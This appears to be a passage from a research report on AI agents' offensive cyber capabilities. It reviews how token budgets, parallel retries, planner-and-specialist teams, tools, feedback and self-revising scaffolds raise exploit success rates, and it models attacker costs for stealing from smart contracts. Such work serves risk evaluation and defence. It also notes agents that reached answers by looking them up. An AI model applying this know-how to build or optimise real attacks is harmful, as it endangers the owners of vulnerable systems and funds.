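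GPT-5.6 Sol came close to succeeding on The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports that AISI said the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so these failures do not show that the network was beyond its abilities.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher with the same budget by solving tasks that older models never could, solving the same tasks more often, or using fewer tokens to solve them. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two of its five runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeeded. Efficiency is the number of tokens the model wrote before solving one of them.

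Across their benchmarks, most of the progress from one generation to the next came from reach and reliability. Reach improved on all six benchmarks they analysed this way, reliability on all but HealthBench, and efficiency on four.

The capture-the-flag tasks were among those four and had one of the largest token savings. Newer models therefore improved in reach, reliability and efficiency on the tasks that most resemble an attack, with the largest gains in reach and reliability on the hardest of these tasks. The comparison might understate the efficiency gain, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model could solve, they found a similar saving.

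Better reach and reliability raise p, the chance that an attack succeeds, while better efficiency lowers C, the cost of the attack. When a run costs $10 and the contract holds $100,000, the change in p matters much more than the change in C. Better reach is also harder for someone setting a bond to prepare for, because knowing that no model could exploit a contract last year doesn't tell them how close models were to exploiting it.

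AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so an attacker with access to several models may do best by also trying an older one.

### One long run or ten short ones

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can use them serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several shorter runs that each start afresh. A long run can get deeper into a problem, but an agent that makes a bad choice early may spend the rest of the run pursuing it. Starting afresh avoids that.

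Splitting a token budget across several runs makes sense only if each run gets enough tokens to have a chance of finishing. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so 100 million tokens would cover three runs with some chance of finishing, while ten runs of 10 million each would all fail.

Above that minimum, whether one longer run or several shorter ones work better depends on why runs fail. The illustrative model succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens and gains 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so a single run of 100 million tokens would succeed about 35% of the time. With two separate runs of 50 million, the chance of at least one success would be 51% if all targets were equally hard, but still 30% if the model always succeeded on some targets and never on the others. The average curve is the same in both cases, so the attacker cannot use it to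 decide how to divide the tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens, but only on the five benchmarks outside security. The scores for ten runs are pass@10.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pulled ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
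| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Ten short runs did better on every benchmark at the largest budget, but the margins varied widely. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the agent has no tools and just answers a question, so even a short run can succeed. On the other three, the agent has to write and run code over many steps, and ten short runs did only slightly better, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum.

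Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though this part of the test had only twelve problems. Some of the trend is expected, since a model that usually succeeds in one run has little to gain from nine more. The strength of the trend is also uncertain because the comparison included only six models.

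Attacks on software resemble the command-line tasks more than the medical questions, so an attacker with a modern model would probably do better to lengthen each run before paying for more runs. However, nobody has published a comparison of longer runs with more runs for security tasks. The runs in AISI's tests are also cheap enough that a thief after $100,000 could pay for ten long ones and wouldn't have to choose between length and number.

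### Attackers and defenders

Larger token budgets might not change the balance between attackers and defenders if extra tokens helped both equally. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested both sides with the same kind of agent and set the budgets in dollars. For offence, the agent attempted 39 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench. For defence, it searched a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated intrusions.

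DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the Cybench challenges with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. On the defensive questions, doubling its cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money lets an attacking agent explore for longer and recover from false starts. An investigating agent often spends the extra money on more searches after it has missed the important evidence.

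Kassianik and colleagues got the offensive result from a single set of runs. They ran the agents with the $2.10 cap, then estimated the result for the $0.80 cap by counting any attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. This avoids random variation between two sets of runs. It should give much the same answer as a real $0.80 cap, because the agents did not know their budgets and could not have adjusted to a smaller one.

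The contrast between attack and defence is weaker than it appears from the DeepSeek figures, because not all the other models followed the same pattern. The table shows what each model gained from spending above $0.80.

| Model | Gain on offence (percentage points) | Gain on defence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

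GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on offence, mainly because it had already solved 91.5% of the offensive challenges for under $0.80 each. Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on the defensive questions, where it already scored 91.3% at the lower cap.

The defensive test also limited each run to 250 messages. DeepSeek v4 Flash reached that limit in 8 of 93 runs with the smaller budget and 14 of 93 with the larger one, so in some runs it could not have spent more money. The questions have been public for years, and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% on them without access to the logs, which suggests that it remembered some of the answers. A larger budget would not improve its score on those questions.

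The experiment gives good evidence that spending a few more dollars makes some models better at attacking, but only weak evidence that defenders get less for their money. It also tests a narrow part of defence, investigating an intrusion that has already happened. Defenders can use AI agents to look for flaws before anyone attacks, which is much closer to the offensive test. The company with the smart contract could pay for long runs against a private copy of its contract, at the same prices a thief would pay, and fix any flaws they found before hiring the maintenance agent.

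A token budget does not help an attacker if the model refuses the task. In the same tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its offensive runs before taking any action, while DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none.

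## Planner and specialist agents working as a team

A single agent's context tends to fill up with web pages and command output, and once the agent has started on one kind of attack, it often fails to go back and try another. Running it for longer fixes neither problem, so developers divide the attack between several agents. Teams have raised success rates in some tests, but they usually also have more tokens, more attempts or better tools, and few tests isolate the effect of teamwork.

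### A planner, a manager and six specialists

Zhu and colleagues built an early team of planner and specialist agents using GPT-4 and tested it on 14 web vulnerabilities. They call it HPTSA, for hierarchical planning and task-specific agents. They first described it in 2024 and published the work at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

HPTSA's planner explores the target website and decides which pages to attack and which kinds of flaw to look for. It passes this plan to a team manager, which chooses the specialists, reads their results and can run one again with more detailed instructions. Four of the six specialists each handle one class of web flaw, a fifth runs an automated vulnerability scanner, and the sixth is a generalist.

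Each specialist works on its own assignment, so the other agents' failures do not fill its context. The manager decides when to move on to another kind of attack, so the specialist doesn't have to. In one run, the manager launched three specialists three times each. The early launches pointed to a promising part of the website, and a later assignment focused on it. Two of the nine launches each exploited a different flaw from the test set.

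### What HPTSA achieved

All 14 flaws became public after the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended, and the team got no description of them. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran a single GPT-4 agent, with and without a description of the flaw, and two open-source security tools that look for known weaknesses. They also tested the team with parts removed. They reported most comparisons as ratios, and the figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from those ratios.

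| System | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 18% | 42% |
| Single agent, no description of the flaw | about 4% | about 21% |
| Single agent, given a description | – | about 75% |
| Team with a generic agent instead of specialists | about 9% | about 21% |
| Specialists launched at random, no planner or manager | about 1% | about 7% |
| Open-source security tools | 0% | 0% |
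| Full team running Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5 | 0% | 0% |

Removing the hierarchy reduced success the most, by a factor of 13 with one attempt and 6 with five. Replacing the specialists with a generic agent cut the one-attempt rate by a factor of 2.1. Removing the specialists' reference documents had the same effect, so part of the team's success came from those documents.

The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. The published ratios are consistent with 13 successes in 70 runs for the full team, three for the single agent and one for the specialists launched at random. If those are the real counts, a second success by the randomly launched specialists would have halved the 13-fold drop.

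A run of the full team cost $4.39 on average, or $24.40 per success. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a human expert would cost $75 for an hour and a half of exploring a website. Llama cost $0.30 per run and Qwen $1.41, but neither ever succeeded. Llama refused 31% of the time, and the open models often kept trying the same wrong approach, which is one of the faults the team was supposed to fix. Adding a planner and a manager apparently helps little when the model is too weak to fill those roles.

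The team also failed when its planner could not find the right page, because the manager could not then assign a specialist to it. Two of the flaws the team never exploited were in parts of the software that the website did not visibly lead to.

The test covered only 14 targets, all open-source web software, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of system. The model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, is also very old.

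### Why the gains from teams and retries overlap

The full team's success rate was 4.3 times the single agent's when each had one attempt, but only 2.0 times when each had five. The team's relative advantage shrank because the extra attempts raised the single agent's success rate about fivefold, but the team's by a factor of only 2.3.

The team reached a success rate of 42%, less than half of what multiplying the two separately measured gains would predict. The single agent starts at about 4%, so a 4.3-fold gain from the team and a fivefold gain from the extra attempts would put the estimate of p at about 90%.

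The gains from teams and retries overlap partly because both can lead to a search for a different flaw. A single agent that starts afresh may do this by chance, while HPTSA's manager can direct it within one run. The run with nine launches counts as one attempt in the pass@1 score, though it gave the specialists nine chances to find something. Neither method helps with a target beyond the model's ability, and several of the 14 may have been.

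The team could still be cheaper than running a single agent several times. A run by the single agent that was told about the flaw cost $3.52. If a run by the agent that wasn't told cost about the same, five runs would cost $17.60 and exploit about 21% of the targets. One run of the team cost $4.39 and exploited 18%. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence for teamwork, but it depends on an assumed cost and very few successes. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the two systems at equal cost.

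### Later teams in security tests

*CVE-Bench* (2025) compared a slightly improved version of the HPTSA team with two single agents on 40 web vulnerabilities, using GPT-4o for all three. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that criticises its own work before each step, had the highest success rate with five attempts. Without a description of the flaw, AutoGPT cost $0.80 per task, compared with $1.70 for the team. The team did beat Cy-Agent, a simpler and cheaper agent built for capture-the-flag tasks.

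AutoGPT's result suggests that an agent can do some of a manager's work itself if its scaffold makes it stop and reconsider. The team's successes also relied heavily on one automated tool available to its database specialist, so the value of the hierarchy is hard to judge.

In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair test by capping every system at $3 per challenge. Their planner gives each task to a new executor agent, which starts with an empty record and returns only a summary before the planner assigns the next task. The researchers ran this team on 200 capture-the-flag challenges, then removed the planner and let one executor attempt each challenge alone.

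| Model | With planner | Without planner | Cost per solved challenge, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 14.0% | $0.52 and $0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 9.0% | $0.22 and $0.11 |

The planner helped both models, but Claude solved only ten more challenges with it and GPT-4o only three more. The rules may also have favoured the team, because a planner could start another executor when one reached its 100-turn limit, whereas an executor working alone had no replacement.

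The benefit of adding a planner disappeared when a cheaper model carried out the tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet planning and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku doing the tasks, the team solved 13.0%, slightly less than Sonnet solved without a planner. An attacker therefore can't count on saving money by pairing one good planner with many cheap specialists.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It tested 13 open-source attack systems on 22 web challenges, all with the same DeepSeek model, and scored each system out of 130 points over two rounds. The best team of agents scored 88 and the best single-agent system scored 77. A plain coding agent with a short prompt scored 72, more than most of the systems built specifically for hacking.

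Some of the weaker teams failed because of how their members worked together. One had three supervisors whose advice sometimes conflicted. In another, the executor reported so little after a failure that the planner assigned nearly the same task again. A third had an agent for running security tools, but the main agent rarely called it.

The winning team avoided most of this by having its agents work separately. One agent explores the website and suggests several lines of attack, then a separate solver pursues each one. When any solver succeeds, the rest can stop. Peng, Li and colleagues describe this stage as closer to independent single agents running in parallel than to a closely coordinated team. The best team thus worked much like repeated attempts, except that an explorer made sure the attempts were not all the same.

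The runner-up, whose agents coordinate more closely, scored 83. Its agents share a structured record of tasks and findings, which loses less information than passing summaries back and forth. So coordination can work, but it depends heavily on the details of the shared memory.

Incalmo, a system for attacking networks of 22 to 50 machines, seems at first to be much stronger evidence for using specialists. A language model plans the attack as broad tasks, and specialists carry them out. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) report in *Incalmo* that, with Claude Sonnet 4, the system captured at least one important file or machine in 37 of 40 simulated networks. The best earlier system, in which the same model wrote its own commands, did so in 3.

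However, Incalmo's specialists are ordinary programs written by experts. When Singer and colleagues replaced them all with language-model agents, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 throughout, the system failed on all three networks they tried. Each agent had only ten steps per task, which may have been too few. Still, most of the increase from 3 networks to 37 seems to come from reliable tools and a good way of calling them. Anthropic notes that some of the tools were built with these test networks in mind and that real networks would require new ones.

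### Teamwork or extra tokens

Agents in a team use extra tokens because they have to read instructions, write reports and often look at the same material twice. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites Anthropic's figure that its multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent.

A single agent given that many tokens would also improve by roughly 10 percentage points, at the rate in AISI's hypothetical example. So if a team uses that many tokens and beats by 10 points a single agent that used fewer, it has shown no benefit from coordination.

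Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this advantage. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same tools and prompts. They matched computation by giving the single agent more steps than each team member. Across 260 combinations of model, task and design, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average.

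Results varied widely around this average, depending on the task. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than single agents on financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Teams of independent agents did 70.0% worse than single agents on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. When a Minecraft team had a coordinator, it gave agents separate jobs, such as looking up a recipe and checking the inventory, that a single agent could do almost immediately.

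Agents can search different pages or functions for flaws at the same time, but turning one flaw into a working exploit is mostly a sequence of steps that each depend on the one before. This would explain why the winning team in the web comparison did well by sending independent solvers in different directions. It also suggests that a team adds less when the attacker already knows where the flaw is.

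None of the six task sets consists of exploits. The closest is Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks include some security work. Single agents completed 34.4% of its tasks, independent agents 35.0%, and teams with a central coordinator, the design most like HPTSA, 27.8%. Each combination of model and design attempted 20 of the tasks, which is too few for the small gain from independent agents to be meaningful and leaves the loss from coordinated teams uncertain.

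The result for independent agents probably understates what an attacker could achieve with them. Kim and colleagues combined the agents' outputs without checking which were right. An attacker with a verifier would keep whichever exploit worked, which makes independent agents equivalent to repeated attempts.

Two studies outside security also suggest that one agent can get much of a team's benefit. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that take several steps of reasoning, when both had the same limit on thinking tokens. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced the specialists with one agent that selects from a library of skills, which are sets of instructions. The single agent performed nearly as well as a team while using far fewer tokens,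 but it chose badly once the library contained too many similar skills.

Splitting an attack among agents can also duplicate the work that uses the most tokens. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) examined 200 runs by agents trying to trigger software flaws. Finding and understanding the relevant code and working out how to trigger the flaw took 60.4% of the tokens. If several specialists each have to understand the same code, the team repeats much of that work.

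On difficult challenges, though, Peng, Li and colleagues found that single agents used more tokens per call to the model than most teams did. A team whose members need only small parts of the record can be cheaper than a single agent, as HPTSA may have been.

### Do stronger models still gain from teams?

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent has fewer failures for a team to correct, but the team still uses tokens on coordination. The threshold is approximate because their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results.

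Newer models have also overcome some of the weaknesses that teams were designed to work around. On simulated networks like those used to test Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding a target when it had only standard tools. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard tools. In the web comparison, most runs failed a challenge that required linking several flaws, but simple single agents using Claude Opus 4.6 completed it.

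Changing the model can matter far more than changing the team. The best agents in the original CVE-Bench experiments, including the HPTSA team, exploited at most 13% of the flaws when given no description of them. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex less than a year later. The early version of the benchmark had faults, including one that let agents pass some tasks without exploiting the target, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

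Teams did better in a test on smart contracts. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents KASS, a team with a planner that consults past security audits, a generator that writes the exploit and a tester that runs and repairs it. If the repairs fail, the planner comes up with a new strategy. Using DeepSeek V3.2, KASS exploited 84.6% of 104 contracts, while Claude Code, a single coding agent, exploited 20.2% with the same model.

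This 64-point gap reflects more than teamwork. Claude Code did not have the planner's audit reports, and the researchers did not give the two systems equal token budgets. Successful exploits also had to follow three coding rules built into KASS's instructions. The contracts were short, and the planner had the type and location of each flaw. An agent trying to steal the $100,000 the company holds in a smart contract might have to find the flaw first.

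Zhang and colleagues also tested KASS without the step that sends failures back to the planner. This test isolates the effect of replanning better than the comparison with Claude Code does, but not fully, because each new plan also gives the system another attempt.

| Model | Without replanning | With up to two new plans | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78.9% | 94.2% | 73% |
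| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 84.6% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.1% | 84.6% | 70% |

Replanning removed a larger share of GPT-5.1's failures than of either other model's, but GPT-5.1 gained the fewest percentage points because it had the fewest failures to correct. Its small gain is therefore only weak evidence that better models benefit less from a team. As with repeated attempts, the gain might be much larger on contracts hard enough that GPT-5.1 usually fails.

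## Tools, feedback and scaffolds that improve themselves

An agent's tools determine what it can do to a target and what it can find out when an exploit fails. An attacker can give the agent better tools without changing the model, or have the agent study its failures and revise its instructions or scaffold. Agents have solved tasks this way that further retries did not solve.

### What tools add when the model stays the same

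Researchers usually measure the value of a tool with an ablation, in which they remove the tool, change nothing else and run the tests again.

Early agents issued one command at a time and read the output, so they could not easily use a program such as a debugger, which keeps running while its user tries one command after another. In 2024, Abramovich and colleagues gave an agent called EnIGMA interactive versions of such tools. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), Ji, Wu and colleagues measured how much such tools helped their own agent, CTFAgent. Removing the interactive tools lowered its success rate from 73% to 61% on InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a competition for high-school students. Removing the hints it looked up while working, instead of the tools, lowered the rate by 14 percentage points.

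Weak tools can also hide what a strong model can do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest in which an agent with good interactive tools solved both web challenges using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two research agents solved neither, even with the strongest model, largely because they could not maintain a web session over several steps.

*DebugHarness* (2026) reports how debugging tools affect the related task of repairing flaws, using DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout. The agent repaired 89.5% of 200 flaws with all its debugging tools, 82.0% with only a standard debugger and 77.0% with none. But the version without a debugger repaired five flaws that the others did not, so an extra tool can occasionally hinder the agent.

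Reference documents seem to help most on the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues found that removing them from HPTSA's specialists more than halved the team's one-attempt success rate but cut the five-attempt rate by only 20%, from 42% to about 34%. Perhaps GPT-4 could produce much of the documents' content without them, but needed several attempts to do so.

Some of the apparent benefit of tools comes from agents looking up the answer. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes an agent that could see blockchain data from after the historical thefts it was supposed to reproduce. Once the researchers blocked this, it exploited 2 of 20 contracts. *CTFusion* (2026) tested D-CIPHER, the planner-and-executor team, with an added instruction not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, though the instruction may also have discouraged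 some legitimate reasoning. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) found runs in which the flag appeared with no sign of an exploit in the tools' output. A real attacker can also look things up, but it won't find a published solution for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

### Learning from a failed test

Blind retries all have the same chance of success against a given target. If the agent learns from each failed test, the chance can change from one try to the next. Write p₁ for the chance on the first try, p₂ for the chance on the second if the first has failed, and so on. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is then

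1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

If every try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three tries is 14%. If feedback doubles the chance after each failure, to 10% and then 20%, that figure rises to 32%. Feedback can also lower the chance of success if the agent draws the wrong lesson from it.

The best data on this for smart contracts come from A1. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tested this system on 36 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025. A1 gives a language model six tools. Four gather information about the contract, one runs a candidate exploit on a private copy of the blockchain, and one converts whatever the exploit took into the blockchain's own currency. After each test, A1 reports to the model whether the exploit made money, what happened step by step and, if it failed, why.

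On one contract, the first test failed because A1 lacked a permission. On the second turn it got the permission, but the test showed no market for the tokens A1 had obtained. On the third turn it found another way to convert them into money.

Six models each ran twice on every contract, with up to five turns per run. For the two best models, both from OpenAI, the table shows how many of the runs still unsolved before each turn succeeded on that turn.

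| Turn | o3-pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 72 (14%) | 9 of 72 (13%) |
| 2 | 17 of 62 (27%) | 8 of 63 (13%) |
| 3 | 6 of 45 (13%) | 6 of 55 (11%) |
| 4 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 49 (10%) |
| 5 | 2 of 35 (6%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |

o3-pro had succeeded in 13.9% of its runs after one turn and 54.2% by the fifth. Among runs that had not yet succeeded, its success rate doubled on the second turn, which suggests that the model learned something from its first failure. With retries that made no use of feedback, that rate should stay level or fall, because the easiest contracts drop out first.

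Because each contract was run twice, feedback can be compared directly with blind retries. Counting only the first turn of each run, o3-pro exploited 9 of the 36 contracts (25%) in two independent tries. Two turns in the same run, with feedback in between, succeeded 37.5% of the time. The second turn cost $0.86, slightly less than the $1.08 for a fresh start. Across all six models, the advantage was smaller, at 17% with feedback against 13% without, and o3 gained almost nothing. With so few successes, part of o3-pro's advantage may be luck.

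The first-turn results may be too high, which would make feedback look less useful than it was. Gervais and Zhou took eight contracts that a model had exploited on its first turn and asked the models to find the flaw without the code. In two of the eight cases, o3-pro confidently named the right flaw, so it must have memorized the incident.

No model exploited the remaining ten contracts, and the failures show how much depends on good feedback. Sometimes the test kept returning the same general error, and the agent kept trying variations on one idea. At least one exploit required time to pass on the blockchain, and A1's test setup gave the agent no natural way to arrange that. A better tool might have solved that problem, but more turns would not have.

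A1's tools also did some of the attacker's work by giving the agent large starting balances and a ready-made way to sell the tokens it took. In the test by Peng and colleagues that produced no complete exploit in 110 tries, agents had to gather the tokens themselves. The contracts and models also differed, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much this help mattered, but the effect could be large.

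People outside the project can't easily remove A1's tools one at a time to see what each contributes. *SmartPoC* (2025) notes that A1 has no publicly runnable version, so the paper compares its own system with an imitation of A1.

Feedback does not make up for a weak model. In *Prompt to Pwn*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran five models through the same loop of writing, compiling and testing exploits. On a benchmark of simple contracts, success ranged from 28.8% for Qwen3-Plus to 67.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The loop and two other aids helped the weaker models, but the researchers concluded that the model and the type of flaw mattered more than the wording of the prompt. On 38 contracts from real thefts, Gemini produced four working exploits and no other model produced more than one.

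All of these models are from 2025. On SCONE-bench, the simulated money new models could take doubled about every 1.3 months that year. A current model would presumably exploit many of A1's contracts on its first turn, and feedback would matter mainly on the rest.

### Five ways to improve an agent for under $36

Wei and colleagues asked how far an attacker could improve an agent with no outside help, meaning no expert and no stronger model to learn from. They tested five methods:

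- running the agent again from scratch
- allowing more rounds of action and response in each run
- having the model read its last failed run and revise its own instructions before the next one
- retraining the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, the order in which it plans, reasons and uses tools

The researchers ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a small open model, in a ready-made agent for capture-the-flag challenges. They used three benchmarks: InterCode CTF, Cybench and NYU CTF, which has 200 challenges from a university competition. For the main comparison, on InterCode, they discarded ten broken tasks, set 54 aside for development and kept 36 for the test. The budget was eight hours on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, which cost under $36. The baseline success rate was 58% for a single run of 20 rounds.

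Revising the instructions worked best. It gave the relative gain of more than 40%, which amounts to about 23 percentage points after ten tries.

Wei and colleagues conclude that revising instructions is more dangerous than plain retries. Their counts of failed tasks, converted here into success rates, show a small difference between the two methods.

| Tries | Plain retries | Revised instructions |
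|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 55% |
| 2 | 68% | 69% |
| 5 | 75% | 78% |
| 10 | 81% | 81% |

The two methods are identical on the first try because there is no failure to learn from yet, so the three-point gap in that row must be chance. That gap is as large as the advantage of revised instructions after five tries. Plain retries were also cheaper, so the budget covered up to 33 of them but at most 15 tries with revised instructions. The failure counts cover only the first ten tries of each. On these tasks, an attacker could get most of the 40% gain by simply trying again.

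Allowing more rounds helped only up to 40. The agent often got stuck repeating the same command. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, it gave essentially the same response from the fifth round on.

To retrain the model, the researchers ran the agent once on the development tasks and trained the model on its 33 successful runs. They report that after five passes through this data, the model did better on the test tasks than the original, whatever the number of tries. After ten passes, it did better on a single try at the development tasks but gained less from retries, because its attempts had become too similar. The average number of test tasks on which it got stuck on one idea doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8.

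A separate count of failures in the same paper makes the improvement on the test tasks less certain. The original model failed 16.2 tasks on average, compared with 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. A training set of 33 runs may be enough to improve an agent, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

By the second redesign of the workflow, the average number of failures had fallen from 16.2 to 13.2. The ninth redesign did no better, at 13.4. The search was noisy because the model was guided only by the success rate on the development tasks, which varied a lot by chance. Much of the improvement came from correct command formatting. The original agent failed about three tasks because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, and the redesigned agents never did.

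### Spending before the attack and during it

An attacker pays for retries, longer runs and revised instructions during an attack, and pays again for every new target. Wei and colleagues call this deployment-time compute. They use the term adaptation-time compute for retraining a model or redesigning a workflow, which costs money before the attack but produces a result the attacker can use against many targets.

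Suppose an attacker spends F on preparation and then c on each of n targets, and each attack succeeds with probability p. On average,

cost per success = (F + n × c) / (n × p)

Each target's share of F shrinks as n grows. For example, if an agent costs $50 per target and succeeds 10% of the time, each success costs $500 on average. Spending $10,000 on preparation would double the success rate to 20%.

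| Number of targets | Cost per success without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $50,250 |
| 200 | $500 | $500 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $300 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $255 |

An attacker with fewer than 200 targets gets cheaper successes without preparation, and one with thousands cuts its cost per success almost in half.

Preparation can still be profitable with fewer targets if each is valuable. For the company with $100,000 in a smart contract, raising an agent's chance of success from 10% to 20% adds $10,000 to the expected theft, which equals the cost of preparing. An operator whose agent maintains ten such contracts would spend only $1,000 per contract on preparation. If the operator had already prepared for some other purpose, there would be no further cost, and the company could not know that.

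Preparation also matters more when the attacker gets only one try, because the attacker can't improve by failing. But Wei and colleagues' small budget allowed little preparation. Retraining and testing the model took 7.1 of the eight hours, and each workflow redesign took about two hours.

All this assumes that preparing for one set of targets helps against another, and *CyberEvolver* gives a reason to doubt it. The paper tested ACE, which builds a written playbook from experience on earlier tasks, with four models on four sets of security tasks. With four tries per task, agents using the playbook averaged a 26% success rate. Agents without one averaged 28% and did better in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. General advice may be of little use when each target has a different weakness.

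Contracts that share code could be more favourable to an attacker, because preparation on one might carry over well to the next. Uranium Finance, the source of most of the money in A1's tests, had adapted its code from another exchange, Uniswap. *CyberEvolver* did not test whether preparation carries over between such contracts, because existing benchmarks don't group tasks by how the flaw works.

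### Do newer models gain as much?

Wei and colleagues' result may tell us little about the best systems, because it comes from a small model on school-level tasks. Their results on harder tasks support this concern. In a single run, the same agent failed more than 37 of Cybench's 40 challenges and about 193 of the 200 in NYU CTF. Small improvements to an agent matter most when many tasks are just out of reach, which was true on InterCode but not on the other two. A much stronger model could have the opposite problem and solve nearly every InterCode task on its first try.

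The closest thing to a replication is *CyberEvolver*, which used four much larger and newer open models, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. After a failed run, a model summarises what happened, diagnoses the cause and scores the run's progress. It then rewrites parts of the scaffold: the overall strategy, the rules for using the command line, the way the agent filters what it reads, and a library of skills. The system produces several versions at once and develops the most promising further, so one bad revision does not ruin the whole attempt.

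The table averages the results over the four models. CyberEvolver made at most 16 runs per target, the same number as the plain agent.

| Tasks | One plain run | 16 plain runs | CyberEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 19% | 26% | 38% |
| AutoPenBench, simulated break-ins | 32% | 45% | 66% |
| CVE-Bench, flaw not described | 15% | 17% | 31% |
| CVE-Bench, flaw described | 19% | 31% | 38% |

Overall, the success rate doubled from 21% with one plain run to 43% with CyberEvolver. This relative gain was larger than Wei and colleagues', and it came on newer models and harder tasks. CyberEvolver solved one challenge that only 4.1% of the 1,096 teams in a university competition had solved.

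The value of feedback was also much clearer. After the fourth plain retry, the next twelve added only 1.4 percentage points on average. In Wei and colleagues' test, retries alone could solve most of the tasks, so feedback could add little. On harder tasks, the same agent fails in much the same way each time, and changing the agent helps more than running it again.

CyberEvolver also used 17.5% fewer tokens than 16 runs of the plain agent. Some of that saving may come from the experiment's setup, because CyberEvolver stopped as soon as it solved a task, while the plain agent always ran 16 times.

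All four models were open, and no comparable test exists for the strongest closed models. The closest evidence is the experiment with KASS, in which replanning removed most of GPT-5.1's failures. But the planner already had the location of each flaw, which makes feedback easier to use.

Even so, the results for open models show that repeating runs until the success rate levels off can underestimate what an attacker could achieve. With these four models, that method would have given 29%, while an attacker could have reached 43% with the same models and no more runs.

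## Where extra compute stops helping

On some targets, paying for more or longer attempts barely improves an attacker's chance of success. A failed attempt may alert the defender, the exploit may be beyond the model's ability, or the provider may refuse to run the attack. With a public smart contract, the attacker can avoid alerting anyone by practising on a copy.

### What an attacker needs to trade tokens for exploits

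*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, by the security researcher Sean Heelan, argues that the number of tokens hacking groups can use will soon limit them more than the number of skilled people they employ. This requires an agent that can search for a solution without human help and a verifier that is fast, accurate and automatic. To search without help, the agent needs an environment to work in, suitable tools and a model good enough to learn from the feedback it gets.

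Writing exploits meets both conditions. For example, a script can check whether an exploit made a program open a network connection it normally couldn't.

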